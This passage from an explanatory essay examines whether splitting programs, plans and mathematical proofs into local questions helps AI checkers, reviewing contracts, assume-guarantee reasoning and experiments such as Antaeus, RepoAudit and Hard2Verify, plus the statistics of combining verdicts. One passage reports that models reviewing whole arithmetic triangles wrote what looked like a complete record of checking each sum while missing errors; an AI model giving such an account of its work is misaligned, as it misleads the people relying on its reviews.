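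This happened in Java's standard library. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, explains that he wrote the library's binary search, including the faulty midpoint line. The bug was found about nine years later, when it broke somebody's program. The same bug was in Jon Bentley's well-known textbook *Programming Pearls*, although Bentley had proved his version correct and then tested it. Bentley describes the line as setting a variable to the average of two others, which is true of mathematical integers. His tests could hardly have exposed the bug, because the sum can exceed the limit only when the list has more than 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) entries. Bloch writes that such a list was inconceivable in the 1980s.

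One repair is `mid = low + (high - low) / 2`, which never computes the large sum. Bloch's original repair for C and C++ was itself faulty because it still added two signed integers, and the C standard does not define the result if such a sum is too large. He corrected the post in 2008 after a reader at Nokia pointed this out.

According to *a survey of binary search*, programmers have argued over whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the integer type. A checker can avoid that argument if the question specifies the type. The answer to "Must mid lie between low and high?" depends on the type, which the question leaves out. The example about x + 1 has the same defect, since adding 1 to the largest 32-bit integer gives a negative number. Line 6 is safe from overflow because `mid + 1` is at most n.

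The Pass and End questions assume that `mid` lies between the bounds, so their answers remain yes on a 32-bit machine. As with the false lemma in the √4 proof, only the faulty step gets a "no". But somebody has to include that step in the decomposition, because the library's code would have passed a list of four questions that took the midpoint for granted.

### Functions that call other functions

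Programmers divide long programs into functions, named pieces of code that other code can call. A checker can judge a function without reading the code of the functions it calls, if the checker has their contracts. At each call, the checker confirms that the called function's precondition holds and may then assume its postcondition. Barkallah and colleagues treat citations between modules the same way, with a lemma's premises and conclusion in place of a contract.

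Suppose a club keeps its member numbers in an ordered list. A function called `register` uses binary search to look for a number and adds it at the end if it is absent. The local question is "The list is in increasing order and doesn't contain 57. The program adds 57 at the end. Must the list still be in increasing order?" The answer is no, since the last entry might be 90. The next search may then miss a number that is in the list. The ten lines of binary search are correct, and the checker can find the fault without seeing them if it knows their precondition, that the list is in order.

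This arrangement also means that no caller needs to be rechecked if someone replaces the search with a faster one that meets the same contract. However, the verdicts on the callers depend on the search actually meeting its contract. Every caller of Java's binary search relied on a postcondition that was false for very long lists.

A contract can also be true but too weak. Wang and colleagues mention an extreme case, the postcondition "true", which every program meets. A function with this contract passes its own check, but the contract is useless for checking the function's callers. The checker then rejects a caller that may be correct, and the remedy is to strengthen the contract of the function it calls. Someone whose function is rejected should therefore look at the contracts it relies on before rewriting its code.

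### Components that rely on each other

Many systems consist of programs that run at the same time. Assume-guarantee reasoning extends contracts to these. Let M and N be two such programs. Suppose M guarantees G as long as its surroundings satisfy the assumption A, and N guarantees A without assuming anything. Then M and N running together guarantee G. In symbols,

⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ N ⟨A⟩ imply ⟨true⟩ M ∥ N ⟨G⟩.

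For example, M might take square roots of sensor readings sent by N and never fail as long as no reading is negative. If N never sends a negative reading, M never fails. Each of the two questions concerns one program and one short statement about the other.

The difficulty comes when N also relies on M. Suppose M and N are servers that each have a maintenance mode, and once a second each copies the other's setting. M's mode stays off if N's does, and N's stays off if M's does. We want to conclude that both modes stay off, but the reasoning looks circular, like the argument about √4 and its half.

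Here the conclusion is sound on two conditions. Both modes must be off at the start, and each server's setting must depend only on the other's setting one second earlier. If a mode ever came on, there would be a first second when this happened, and the other mode would have had to be on before that. In general, circular assumptions are safe if A and G both hold at the start, if A holding up to step t ensures that G holds up to step t + 1, and if the same is true with A and G exchanged. (A step must also be a unit, which threads that change each other's data midway can violate.)

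Attaching a time to every claim removes the cycle from the dependency graph. "M is off at second 5" depends on "N is off at second 4", which depends on "M is off at second 3", and so on back to the start.

That doesn't work for claims that something will eventually happen. For the two servers, M's mode eventually comes on if N's does, and N's eventually comes on if M's does, yet both modes may stay off forever. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so neither claim can rest on an earlier one.

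Functions that call themselves raise the same issue. To check one, we assume its contract for the inner call. A function `f` whose entire body is "return f(n)" passes this check for any postcondition, because it never finishes. The usual safeguard is to require something to get smaller with every call. Wang and colleagues give a sound example, a lemma that the sum of a list equals its last number plus the sum of the others. Its proof applies the lemma to the same list without its first number, so the proof reaches a list of two numbers after finitely many steps.

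### Plans

Each action in a plan has conditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold afterwards, much like preconditions and postconditions. In STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, the state of the world is a set of facts, and an action is possible if all its conditions are in that set. The action changes the state by removing the facts it makes false and adding those it makes true. The local question for each action is whether its conditions hold when its turn comes, and a last question is whether the final state includes the goal.

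Suppose an online shop stores each customer's full name in one column of its database and wants separate columns for first and last names. An engineer writes this plan:

| Step | Conditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn off name changes | None | Names are frozen | Nothing |
| 2. Add two empty columns | None | The new columns exist | Nothing |
| 3. Split every name into the new columns | The new columns exist; names are frozen | The new columns match the old one | Nothing |
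| 4. Restart the website with new software | None | The new software is running | Names are frozen |
| 5. Switch the website to the new columns | The new columns match the old one; the new software is running; names are frozen | The website uses the new columns | Nothing |

Each step is sensible on its own, and steps 1 to 4 are possible when their turns come. But step 4 restarts the website, which restores its default settings and lets customers change their names again. This undoes the freeze that step 5 needs, so the answer to the local question for step 5 is no. If the engineer goes ahead anyway, a customer who changes her name just after the restart will have her new name only in the old column, and the website will show her former name after step 5.

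Moving the restart to the beginning repairs the plan. Freezing names again between steps 4 and 5 restores the missing condition but may not repair the plan, because a customer may already have changed her name by then. The table would still list the new columns as matching the old one, because no step makes that false and the table leaves out what customers do. STRIPS assumes that facts stay the same unless an action in the plan changes them, which is not true of a live website. The engineer would have to list "the new columns match the old one" among the facts that step 4 may make false.

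Once someone has listed the conditions and effects, an ordinary program can keep track of the facts. The AI is more useful for checking the lists, by answering questions like "Does restarting this website turn name changes back on?" Logic alone can't answer that, so the AI also needs the website's configuration.

### When nobody has written the contract

Most human-written code has no contracts. A function may have a name, a comment and a few tests, but these record only part of what the author intended. An AI has to infer the contracts before it can ask the questions, and it may infer what the code does instead of what it should do.

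Suppose a shop wants to take 10 percent off orders of $100 or more, but its code tests for `total > 100`. An AI that reads only this function would probably infer the postcondition "orders over $100 cost 10 percent less". The code satisfies that postcondition, so the answer to every local question is yes, even though a customer who spends exactly $100 pays too much. Answering those questions more carefully would not reveal the mistake. The AI could find it by comparing the function with the shop's published terms, or by asking the author whether an order of exactly $100 should get the discount, which she can answer quickly.

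Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026), in *Antaeus*, give a real example from libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines. One function sets how long libvirt waits for a reply from software inside a virtual machine. It checks its input, passes on the request and handles errors, and every line is correct. But it doesn't reject users with read-only access, who could set the waiting time to zero and disrupt the service. Nothing in the function states the requirement that functions which change something must reject read-only users, but an expert could work it out from similar libvirt functions, which do have the check.

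Contracts written by an AI also need checking. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write contracts for 36 programs and confirmed by hand that 22 of them were correct. Checking by hand could take several hours for a single program. A small omission can make a contract wrong. In the example of the largest sum, the contract requires that some stretch has the returned sum and that no stretch has a larger one. Without the first requirement, a program could meet the contract by always returning an enormous number. And if the contract requires the stretch to contain at least one number, no program can meet it for an empty list.

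### What splitting adds when software gives the verdicts

In some experiments, an AI writes the missing invariants and proofs, and a mechanical verifier gives the verdicts. These experiments measure whether smaller pieces of code are easier for an AI to handle, but they can't measure how often an AI's own verdicts are right.

Wang and colleagues built a system called Prometheus for Dafny, a programming language whose verifier accepts a program only if it can prove that the program meets its contract. Prometheus moves an inner loop into a separate function, gives that function a contract, gets Dafny to accept both parts, and merges them again. It also breaks difficult lemmas into smaller ones. The comparison system used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but only fed Dafny's error messages back to it.

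On the 22 programs with confirmed contracts, which GPT-4 had written, Prometheus succeeded with 19 and the comparison system with 15. The difference came entirely from the 10 programs with nested loops, where Prometheus succeeded with all 10 and the comparison system with 6. Each system succeeded with 9 of the other 12. On 90 simpler programs from an existing collection, the scores were 90 and 89. Splitting seems to help when the parts of a program are entangled, and to make little difference when there is little to separate.

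Wang and colleagues also wrote eight harder programs by hand and gave both systems an outline of each proof in ordinary language. Prometheus succeeded with seven programs in at least one of five runs, and the comparison system with two. Prometheus succeeded in 18 of its 40 individual runs and the comparison system in 6 of its 40. Retrying is harmless here because Dafny rejects a wrong proof however often the AI submits it. It would be dangerous with a fallible checker, which could correctly reject a false claim four times and then accept it on the fifth.

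More splitting was not always better. For eight of the nested-loop programs, Wang and colleagues varied how much of the outer loop's data the inner function received. Prometheus succeeded with seven programs when the function received all of the data, seven when it received all the inputs without the intermediate results, and five when it received only the part of the list it needed. The main difficulty in the last case was relating what had been proved about that part back to the full list. Eight programs are too few to be conclusive, but the same problem could arise in a proof when a lemma is so specialised that applying it takes more work than proving it.

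*Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar idea on theorems from human-written projects for Coq, an interactive theorem prover. The system, Cobblestone, has GPT-4 write a complete proof. Coq normally stops at the first error, but Cobblestone puts a placeholder there and continues, so it can identify which later parts are sound. It keeps those parts and tries again on the rest. It proved 48 of 100 theorems from a widely used collection and 38 of 100 from a project on graph colouring. GPT-4 proved 25 and 19 with the same number of attempts but without splitting.

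However, Cobblestone also uses CoqHammer, an automatic prover that involves no language model. Without it, Cobblestone's scores fell to 25 and 16, no better than GPT-4 with unsplit proofs. Kasibatla and colleagues also counted the theorems that either GPT-4 or CoqHammer could prove on its own, and the totals were 37 and 31. Splitting therefore added 11 and 7 theorems, apparently by producing pieces small enough for the automatic prover. This suggests using a conventional tool for the pieces it can settle and the AI for the rest.

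A person's way of splitting may also be better than the AI's. On the graph-colouring theorems, Cobblestone's score rose from 38 to 43 with the lemmas from the human proof, and to 52 with that proof's division into cases as well. On the other collection, the corresponding scores were 48, 50 and 47, so the division into cases didn't help.

### One function at a time, or the whole repository

Reviews of human-written code in which the AI gives the verdicts are closer to the situation of someone who wants a program checked. The obvious way to split such a program, showing the AI one function at a time, works poorly if the AI sees nothing else.

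*RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for three kinds of memory error in 15 open-source projects with an average of 251,000 lines. In one example, a function can return a null pointer, meaning a reference to no data, and another function uses the result without checking it, which crashes the program. The error is in the combination, since either function could be correct under a suitable contract. The first function's contract could rule out returning a null pointer, or the second's could require it to handle one.

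Their system, RepoAudit, also gives the AI one function at a time, but it follows a suspicious value from function to function and stores what it finds. For the null pointer, it would record when the function returns one. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RepoAudit found 40 real bugs and raised 11 false alarms. The same model found only 1 of the 40 when given just the function with the bug, and 10 when given all the relevant functions in a single prompt. The comparison favours RepoAudit, because Guo and colleagues tested these two simpler methods only on bugs that RepoAudit had already found. But the simpler methods also had an advantage, because somebody had picked out the relevant functions for them.

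Before reporting a bug that spans several functions, RepoAudit has an AI check whether the conditions along the bug's path contradict each other, which would mean the program can't follow that path. A conventional program separately checks that events along the path are in a possible order. When Guo and colleagues removed both checks, false alarms rose from 11 to 38, and the number of real bugs found stayed at 40. They did not remove the checks one at a time, so it is unclear how much the AI's answers contributed.

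The rule against using a null pointer applies to every program, so RepoAudit doesn't need to know what a project is for. Armillotta and colleagues chose flaws for which this knowledge is essential, such as the missing check in libvirt. They collected 35 human-written projects, each with one confirmed flaw of this kind, and ran every method three times, counting a flaw as found if at least one run found it. With Claude Opus 4.7, the results were:

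| What the AI saw | Flaws found, out of 35 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Each selected function in isolation | 9 | 2,009 |
| Each selected function with related code and a summary of the project (Antaeus) | 20 | 1,732 |
| The whole repository, to explore freely | 5 | 410 |
| The whole repository, with a ranked list of functions to look at | 13 | 1,060 |

The AI did worst when it had free access to everything, probably because it examined only a small part of the code. Antaeus makes the AI examine every selected function and gives it the code and definitions that the function uses, along with a description of the project's users, protected data and interfaces. The AI found 13 flaws without the related code and 11 without the description. It found the libvirt flaw only when it had the description. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, finding 8 flaws when given isolated functions and 14 with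 Antaeus.

*Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) mentions that Anthropic gave its code-review agents access to more of the repository after finding that they needed it to detect a critical bug. But *AACR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI code review, identifies irrelevant retrieved code as a significant cause of wrong review comments. The context that helped in Antaeus was selected for a fixed purpose and was close to what a contract would have supplied.

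The false alarms are a serious problem for anyone using such a system. Antaeus raised about 87 for every flaw it found, and flagged more than a quarter of the functions it examined. Some of the alarms may concern real flaws that nobody has confirmed yet, so the true ratio could be lower. Even so, a person would have to check a long list of alarms, most of them about code that is fine.

Antaeus already discards many complaints by comparing similar functions. If the AI makes the same complaint about most of them, Antaeus treats the behaviour as normal for the project. This cut the false alarms from 2,309 to 1,732 without discarding any reports of the known flaws. But the method infers the contract from what most of the code does, so it would miss a mistake that an author made in every similar function. The test was unlikely to expose this weakness, because Armillotta and colleagues counted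 only one known flaw per project.

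## Do AI checkers find more errors in a proof that has been split?

The most relevant evidence for long human-written proofs comes from ArxivMathGradingBench, a collection of 100 corrected papers that Barkallah and colleagues gathered from arXiv, a website where mathematicians post their work. In their revision notes, the papers' authors located 109 errors in all. Barkallah and colleagues gave the uncorrected versions to an AI and counted how many of these errors it found.

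The researchers compared two ways of using the same model, GPT-5.4 mini. In the first, the model read the whole paper as a referee would and listed the errors it found and where they were. In the second, it split the paper into modules, checked each one, and then reviewed its complaints against the original paper. The researchers ran each method up to eight times on every paper and pooled the complaints.

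The results are given as recall (the share of known errors that the checker finds) and precision (the share of its complaints that match a known error). Extra runs of the checker tend to raise recall and lower precision, because they can add complaints to the pool but never remove any.

AI checkers did better on every measure when the proof was split, regardless of the number of runs. They found more of the known errors, made fewer complaints that matched none of them, and more often found every known error in a paper. They also had higher recall at any given precision. With or without splitting, they still missed roughly 40 percent of the known errors after eight runs, so the lack of a complaint about a lemma is only weak evidence that the lemma is correct.

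Both methods also made several complaints per paper that matched no known error. Some of these may have been correct, because the list contains only the errors that authors disclosed. If a checker makes five complaints about a paper and one matches the only known error, its measured precision is 20 percent. If two of the other complaints identify real mistakes that the author never noticed, its true precision is 60 percent. Barkallah and colleagues therefore treat their precision figures as lower bounds.

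That reasoning assumes that every match is a genuine discovery, but a complaint counts as a match if it names the right lemma or a step inside its proof, even if the stated reason is wrong. Such lucky matches inflate both precision and recall. On 35 of the papers, Barkallah and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which a complaint had to name the same numbered result as the author's note, and the advantage of splitting grew. But the stricter rule still doesn't check the reason for the complaint. And since every paper in the collection has a known error, the test can't show how often either method would report no errors in a correct paper.

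### Competition solutions written by AI

AI-written proofs are less like the mathematician's 60 pages, but some collections of them label every step as right or wrong, which makes false alarms easier to count. Hard2Verify has 1,860 labeled steps in 200 AI-written solutions to 80 problems from olympiads and the Putnam, a competition for university students. With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both of Barkallah and colleagues' methods found about 90 percent of the wrong steps, but splitting flagged 28 percent fewer correct steps as wrong per solution.

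Checkers also identified many more of the flawed solutions when the solutions were split, though not always with higher precision. This is compatible with the similar recall for steps, because a solution with ten wrong steps counts ten times in the recall for steps and only once in the recall for solutions.

Barkallah and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

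| Version | Result on Hard2Verify |
|---|---|
| Modules, with all checks | Best |
| Modules, but no check that they match the original | Slightly worse, and about a quarter cheaper |
| Rewritten proof, read all at once | Worse than the full method, better than reading the original all at once |
| Modules, but no final review of the complaints | Worse than reading the original all at once |
| Each original step, with the whole solution shown | Fewer false alarms, but six runs needed to match the recall of one whole-text run |
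| Each original step, with only the problem shown | Far worse, with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.61 after four runs |

The fourth row is evidence against relying on local verdicts alone. In the final review, the model rereads the whole solution and can overrule the local verdicts or add to them. When Barkallah and colleagues told it to accept the local complaints as they stood, the split method did worse than a single reading of the whole text.

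Part of this may be due to how Hard2Verify labels steps. It counts a step as wrong if the step contains an error or relies on an earlier error, whereas a local question assumes that the earlier claims are true. In the √4 proof, the lemma is false, and the claim about a, the claim about b and the contradiction all rely on it, so Hard2Verify would label all four as wrong. A checker that answered every local question correctly would reject only the lemma, and its recall would be one in four. The other three could be caught by using the dependency graph to mark every claim that relies on the lemma.

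The last two rows suggest that asking many small questions is not enough. The solutions averaged 9.3 original steps and 9.9 modules, so the number of questions was almost the same. The main difference is that each module states its premises and conclusion. The third row supports this, since the rewritten proof was easier to check even for a model that read all of it at once.

### Research proofs written by AI

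First Proof is a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems from their own research, and experts referee the answers. Barkallah and colleagues selected 16 of these AI-written proofs on which the referees agreed. Three were essentially flawless, and the other 13 contained 24 distinct errors. GPT-5.5 checked the proofs with web access. Under both methods, it had the same detailed instructions to look up definitions, confirm every condition of every cited theorem, and search for counterexamples.

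This experiment tests the local verdicts better because the final review was much more restricted. It couldn't add errors to the list, and it could dismiss a complaint only by quoting a passage of the original that supplied the missing reasoning. Every error in the final list had to come from a local question, except any found by an initial check that the proof addressed the right problem.

In a single run, splitting had a recall of 0.66 and whole-text reading 0.54, with almost equal precision (0.77 and 0.76). More runs raised the recall of splitting to 0.71 but barely changed that of whole-text reading. There were 24 errors in total, so the single-run difference is about three errors. GPT-5.5 judged whether each complaint matched one from the referees. Barkallah and colleagues checked eight of the matches it had accepted for splitting and disagreed with two. They report no such check for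 whole-text reading, so human marking might narrow the gap or widen it.

The split method is also much more expensive. Eight runs on one arXiv paper cost an average of $7.72 with splitting and $0.76 without. On Hard2Verify, the local questions made up about 35 percent of the split method's cost. Rewriting the proofs and confirming that the modules matched the originals made up just over half.

At these prices, one run with splitting costs about as much as nine or ten whole-text runs. Barkallah and colleagues argue that the extra whole-text runs would not do as well. The First Proof result supports them, since repeated whole-text runs there kept finding much the same errors. A few dollars is also a small expense for a paper that took a year to write.

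### Twenty-one proofs and an unstated assumption

Sun tested several checking methods on 21 AI-written proofs from an earlier round of First Proof. Experts had judged 11 of them sound and 10 flawed. The structured agent expands every step and records its premises, sorted by origin. A simpler version also works sentence by sentence, but writes an ordinary comment on each step without sorting the premises. All the methods used GPT-5.4, three of them through Codex, OpenAI's software that lets a model work with files. The table shows averages over three trials, and a rejection counted only if the method also located a faulty step.

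| Method | Sound proofs accepted, out of 11 | Flawed proofs rejected, out of 10 | Correct, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Whole text, in Codex | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Sentence by sentence, in Codex | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Structured agent, in Codex | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Both versions of splitting judged about two more proofs correctly than whole-text reading did. The simpler version did as well as the structured one, so the totals don't support Sun's claim that the structured record is indispensable. The record may have changed the balance of mistakes. The structured agent accepted no flawed proofs and rejected three sound ones, while the simpler version accepted one flawed proof and rejected two sound ones. A difference of one proof for each kind of mistake could easily be chance.

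Sentence-by-sentence checking may have succeeded where checking the original steps on Hard2Verify did poorly because Sun's simpler version did more than ask one question per step. It could return to a step it had left open, split it further, search for references, and re-examine any suspected flaw.

The structured agent's perfect record on flawed proofs was also less reliable than it looks. Sun cut one of these proofs down to its first argument, added an assumption that had distracted the agent, and ran the agent ten more times. It accepted the proof once. When it called the faulty step flawed, it objected that the step contradicted something established earlier. That is a poor reason, because the step was part of a proof by contradiction, where reaching a contradiction is the aim. A checker would make the same mistake if it rejected the proof that √2 is irrational because "2 divides a and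 b" conflicts with "a/b is in lowest terms". An author would rightly ignore that complaint, and might then overlook a real error in the same step.

The agent rejected three sound proofs, including the one that omits the assumption that a subgroup Γ of a Lie group is linear, meaning that it has the same structure as a group of finite-sized matrices. The Lie group is real and semisimple, a certain kind of continuous group of symmetries. Many such groups are linear, like the group of all 2 × 2 real matrices with determinant 1, but some are not. For example, that matrix group has a "double cover", a larger group with two elements for every matrix, which is not linear.

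The agent had only the general definition, not the specialists' convention. In effect, it had to decide whether a subgroup Γ of a real semisimple Lie group must be linear, and the right answer is no. It would not add the missing assumption itself, so it could not complete the step that needed it.

Sun later gave the agent both the assumption that the group was linear and an outline of the official solution, and the agent then accepted the proof. We don't know whether the assumption alone would have been enough.

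The other two false alarms came from a similar convention. Two proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem described as positive semidefinite. The definition allows zeros on the diagonal, as in the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), but specialists assume that the matrices used in this setting have positive diagonal entries.

Rejecting 3 of 11 sound proofs is a high rate of false alarms. Sun sees these rejections as a sign of the agent's care, and a reader from another field might welcome having the missing assumption pointed out. A proof's author could reduce these false alarms by writing down the field's conventions and attaching them to the local questions.

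### How good is the whole-text reading?

These comparisons depend on how well the AI checks an unsplit proof, which varies greatly with the model and the instructions. Sun also gave the 21 proofs to Gemini 3.1 Pro without splitting them. When asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" instead of to say whether the proof was correct, Gemini classified all 21 correctly, three more than the structured agent.

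Sun suspects that Gemini was trained on the answers. The First Proof solutions and the experts' comments are public, and a model trained on them could recognise a correct argument without checking its details. This is plausible, but the same could be true of GPT-5.4. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed contact with First Proof material, but the logs don't record what a model learned in training. Gemini may instead be a better checker, or its instruction may have been better. Distinguishing between these explanations would require new proofs.

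The wording of the instructions can matter this much. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had one model, Qwen3-30B, check 204 competition proofs, mostly AI-written, under several different instructions. With one instruction, only 18 percent of the proofs the model accepted were correct. With another, 58 percent were, but the model rejected about 13 percent of the correct proofs, nearly all of which it had accepted under the first instruction. This change is larger than any difference between split and unsplit proofs in Sun's experiment.

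Mahdavi and colleagues also tested splitting. They had a model mark where each step of a proof ends, judge the steps independently and combine the results. They found no improvement, although they mention other researchers who had reported one. Their negative result agrees with the one for original steps on Hard2Verify. Both splits left the author's sentences unchanged and did not state the premises of each step.

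Tests on machine-written proofs could also understate the benefit of splitting, because a checker that reads the original text can pick up clues unrelated to the mathematics, and rewriting the proof into modules may remove them. In a collection of 292 machine-written proofs, a rule that used only two such clues was right 65 percent of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule took the word "triangle" as a sign that a proof was wrong and a row of three dashes as a sign that it was right. These clues worked because language models often fail at geometry, and the models that wrote the most correct proofs happened to separate sections with dashes. Human-written papers contain different clues.

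There is also evidence that an AI can find a subtle error in a human-written paper without splitting it. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) describe having Gemini review a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough, then repeatedly criticise its own findings and revise the review. Gemini found a fatal flaw that human readers had missed at first. A definition in the preprint required a consistency property to hold perfectly, but the construction achieved it only statistically, so the property could fail with a very small probability.

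Woodruff and colleagues report that ordinary instructions often produce superficial reviews, so the repeated self-criticism seems to have been important. But they chose this case because it was a success, so it doesn't show how often the approach works. A checker working on the split proof could find the same flaw if its question about the construction included the exact definition, but would miss it if it were asked only whether the construction was "consistent".

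### Older models, and much simpler texts

Fang and colleagues tested splitting on arithmetic, which made for a cleaner test because there was no mathematical prose to interpret. A computer program wrote a row of four-digit numbers, then a row containing the sum of each neighbouring pair, and so on until one number was left. A triangle that starts with eight numbers takes 28 additions. The program generated 500 triangles of each size, and each triangle had a 50 percent chance of being given one wrong digit.

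The checkers were four Qwen2.5 models from 2024. In the whole-text version, the model read all the additions at once, with instructions to examine every one. In the split version, it got one addition at a time and nothing else. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are high only if the checker both accepts most of the correct triangles and finds the error in most of the faulty ones.

| Model size (parameters) | 1 addition: whole / split | 6 additions: whole / split | 15 additions: whole / split | 28 additions: whole / split |
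|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 82.3 / 97.1 | 89.5 / 89.6 | 72.8 / 84.8 | 51.5 / 70.7 |
| 14 billion | 97.1 / 99.0 | 94.2 / 95.1 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 62.9 / 86.8 |
| 32 billion | 100.0 / 99.8 | 97.0 / 99.4 | 80.6 / 95.8 | 56.3 / 91.4 |
| 72 billion | 99.6 / 98.7 | 93.3 / 97.9 | 46.3 / 98.1 | 49.5 / 98.1 |

The largest model could check a single addition almost perfectly, but its score fell by half when it had to check 28 in a row. The models that read the whole triangle wrote what looked like a complete record of checking each sum, so an impressive written review is no evidence that the model checked anything.

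Real solutions are harder to split. ProcessBench contains AI-written solutions to mathematics problems, and people have marked the first wrong step in each faulty one. Fang and colleagues split the solutions into paragraphs and showed the checker all the earlier paragraphs each time. The results for the 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems were:

| Model | Sound solutions accepted (%): whole / split | First error located (%): whole / split | Combined score: whole / split |
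|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 46.0 / 74.9 | 25.4 / 30.1 | 32.7 / 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 76.4 / 83.4 | 30.9 / 42.3 | 44.0 / 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 90.0 / 79.9 | 22.4 / 55.0 | 35.9 / 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 88.5 / 84.0 | 33.7 / 49.4 | 48.9 / 62.2 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 90.0 / 64.6 | 30.9 / 57.0 | 46.0 / 60.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.1 / 67.2 | 47.3 / 57.6 | 56.8 / 62.0 |

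All six models located more errors when the text was split, but four also rejected correct solutions more often. Llama 3.3's false-alarm rate rose from 10 to 35 percent, even though its combined score improved. The figures for unsplit text come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so differences in the instructions given to the models may account for some of the gains.

Fang and colleagues also compared their method with PARC, a system that first picks out the premises of each step and shows the checker only those. On the easiest problems, from primary-school mathematics, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.1 with PARC, 75.6 when it read the whole text, and 80.3 when the text was split by paragraph. The smaller models also scored lower with PARC than with paragraph splitting. A plausible reason is that PARC's language model sometimes leaves out a premise.

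### Is it the length?

The experiments only partly support the usual explanation for the benefit of splitting, which is that AI systems handle short inputs better than long ones. On Hard2Verify, the input for whole-text reading averaged about 2,600 tokens, including the instructions, and the local questions averaged about 1,700. Neither is long for current models, and the difference is modest. Reading the rewritten proof all at once also worked better than reading the original all at once, even though the checker was given the original along with the rewrite and so had more to read.

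The number triangles point to a different explanation. Twenty-eight short sums fit on half a page, so length can hardly be the problem. But a larger triangle has more separate sums to check at once. The model may miss errors in a whole proof for the same reason, because it gives some steps less attention than it would if asked about each one separately.

Checking a claim on its own may also help when the surrounding argument has misled the checker. Barkallah and colleagues mention work by Dang and colleagues on systems in which one AI writes proofs and another grades them. The grader could repeatedly miss the same basic mistake across similar proofs. Dang and colleagues therefore extracted the doubtful lemmas and had the AI check them in a fresh conversation, without the proofs that relied on them.

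Length may still matter for full papers. Splitting improved recall for individual errors on the arXiv papers, which averaged about 24,000 tokens of input, nearly ten times as much as the competition solutions. But the papers also contain harder mathematics and were written by people. A direct test would place the same proof in papers of different lengths and ask the checker to check only that proof.

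### Do better models need splitting less?

In these experiments, the benefit of splitting doesn't shrink as models improve, which suggests that splitting does more than make up for the weaknesses of current models. On the triangles with 28 additions, splitting raised the score of the smallest Qwen model by 19 points and that of the largest by 49. Barkallah and colleagues found that splitting gave GPT-5.4 nano, mini and the full model a considerable advantage on 35 of the arXiv papers. On the First Proof problems, splitting also helped GPT-5.5, but it found only a few more errors.

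However, splitting can't add much once a model checks the whole text almost perfectly. With a single addition, the two largest Qwen models scored at least 99.6 without splitting and slightly less with it. Gemini's 21 out of 21 would be another example if the answers had not leaked. A stronger model may therefore not need splitting for a two-page competition solution but still benefit from it on a 60-page proof, where even the best of these methods missed many known errors.

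## Combining many verdicts into one

An author with verdicts on 200 individual steps still wants to know whether the whole proof is correct. The obvious rule is to pass the proof only if every step passes, because one false step can invalidate it. This rule works if the checker is perfect, but it rejects many correct proofs when the checker is fallible.

Suppose a proof has n steps. The checker raises a false alarm on a correct step with probability a, and misses the flaw in a wrong step with probability b. Suppose also that its mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake on one step makes a mistake on another no more or less likely. A sound proof passes only if the checker gets through all n steps without a false alarm, so the probability that it fails is

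1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

A proof with exactly one flaw passes if the checker misses the flaw and raises no false alarm on the other n − 1 steps. The probability of that is

b(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹.

The table shows both for a checker that misses 20 percent of flaws.

| Steps | False alarms per correct step | Sound proofs that fail | Proofs with one flaw that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 39% | 12% |
| 200 | 1% | 87% | 3% |
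| 50 | 0.1% | 5% | 19% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 7% |

Longer proofs trigger more false alarms, but the chance of missing the flaw stays at 20 percent in every row. Longer flawed proofs pass less often only because the checker is more likely to object to a correct step, where the author will find no error.

If a proof has 200 steps and the checker has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a failure gives almost no evidence that the proof is flawed. Sound proofs fail 87 percent of the time and flawed ones 97 percent. If 30 percent of such proofs have a flaw, about 32 percent of those that fail have one. For 95 percent of sound 200-step proofs to pass, the checker could raise only one false alarm in about 3,900 correct steps. Code reviewers have far higher false-alarm rates. Antaeus wrongly flags more than one correct function in four, and at that rate a correct program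 with ten functions would fail about 94 percent of the time.

The individual objections are still useful. A 1 percent false alarm rate means an average of two false alarms in 200 steps, which is few enough for an author to look into. The dependency graph also helps a little. If the main theorem relies on only 120 of the 200 steps, a false alarm on one of the other 80 is no reason to doubt the theorem.

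### What a pass is worth

Suppose 30 of 100 papers contain one flaw each and the other 70 contain none. The checker misses 20 percent of the flaws, so it passes 6 of the flawed papers. Ignoring false alarms, it also passes all 70 sound papers. Of the 76 papers that pass, 6 are flawed, so a pass lowers the chance of a flaw from 30 percent to about 8 percent.

False alarms barely change this figure. A sound proof has to survive n chances of a false alarm and a flawed one n − 1, so both groups shrink by almost the same factor. The exact chance of a flaw after a pass is

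0.3b / (0.3b + 0.7(1 − a)),

which doesn't contain n. But longer proofs also give their authors more opportunities to go wrong. If we treat a 400-step proof as two independent 200-step halves of this kind, the chance of a flaw is 51 percent before the check and about 15 percent after a pass.

The result depends as much on the starting figure, the share of papers with a flaw, as on the checker. If that share were 5 percent, a paper that passed would have about a 1 percent chance of a flaw. The 20 percent used for b may be too low, since b was about 40 percent on the arXiv papers. With that value and the original starting figure, a paper that passed would have about a 15 percent chance of a flaw instead of 8.

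### Asking again, and rejecting on any objection

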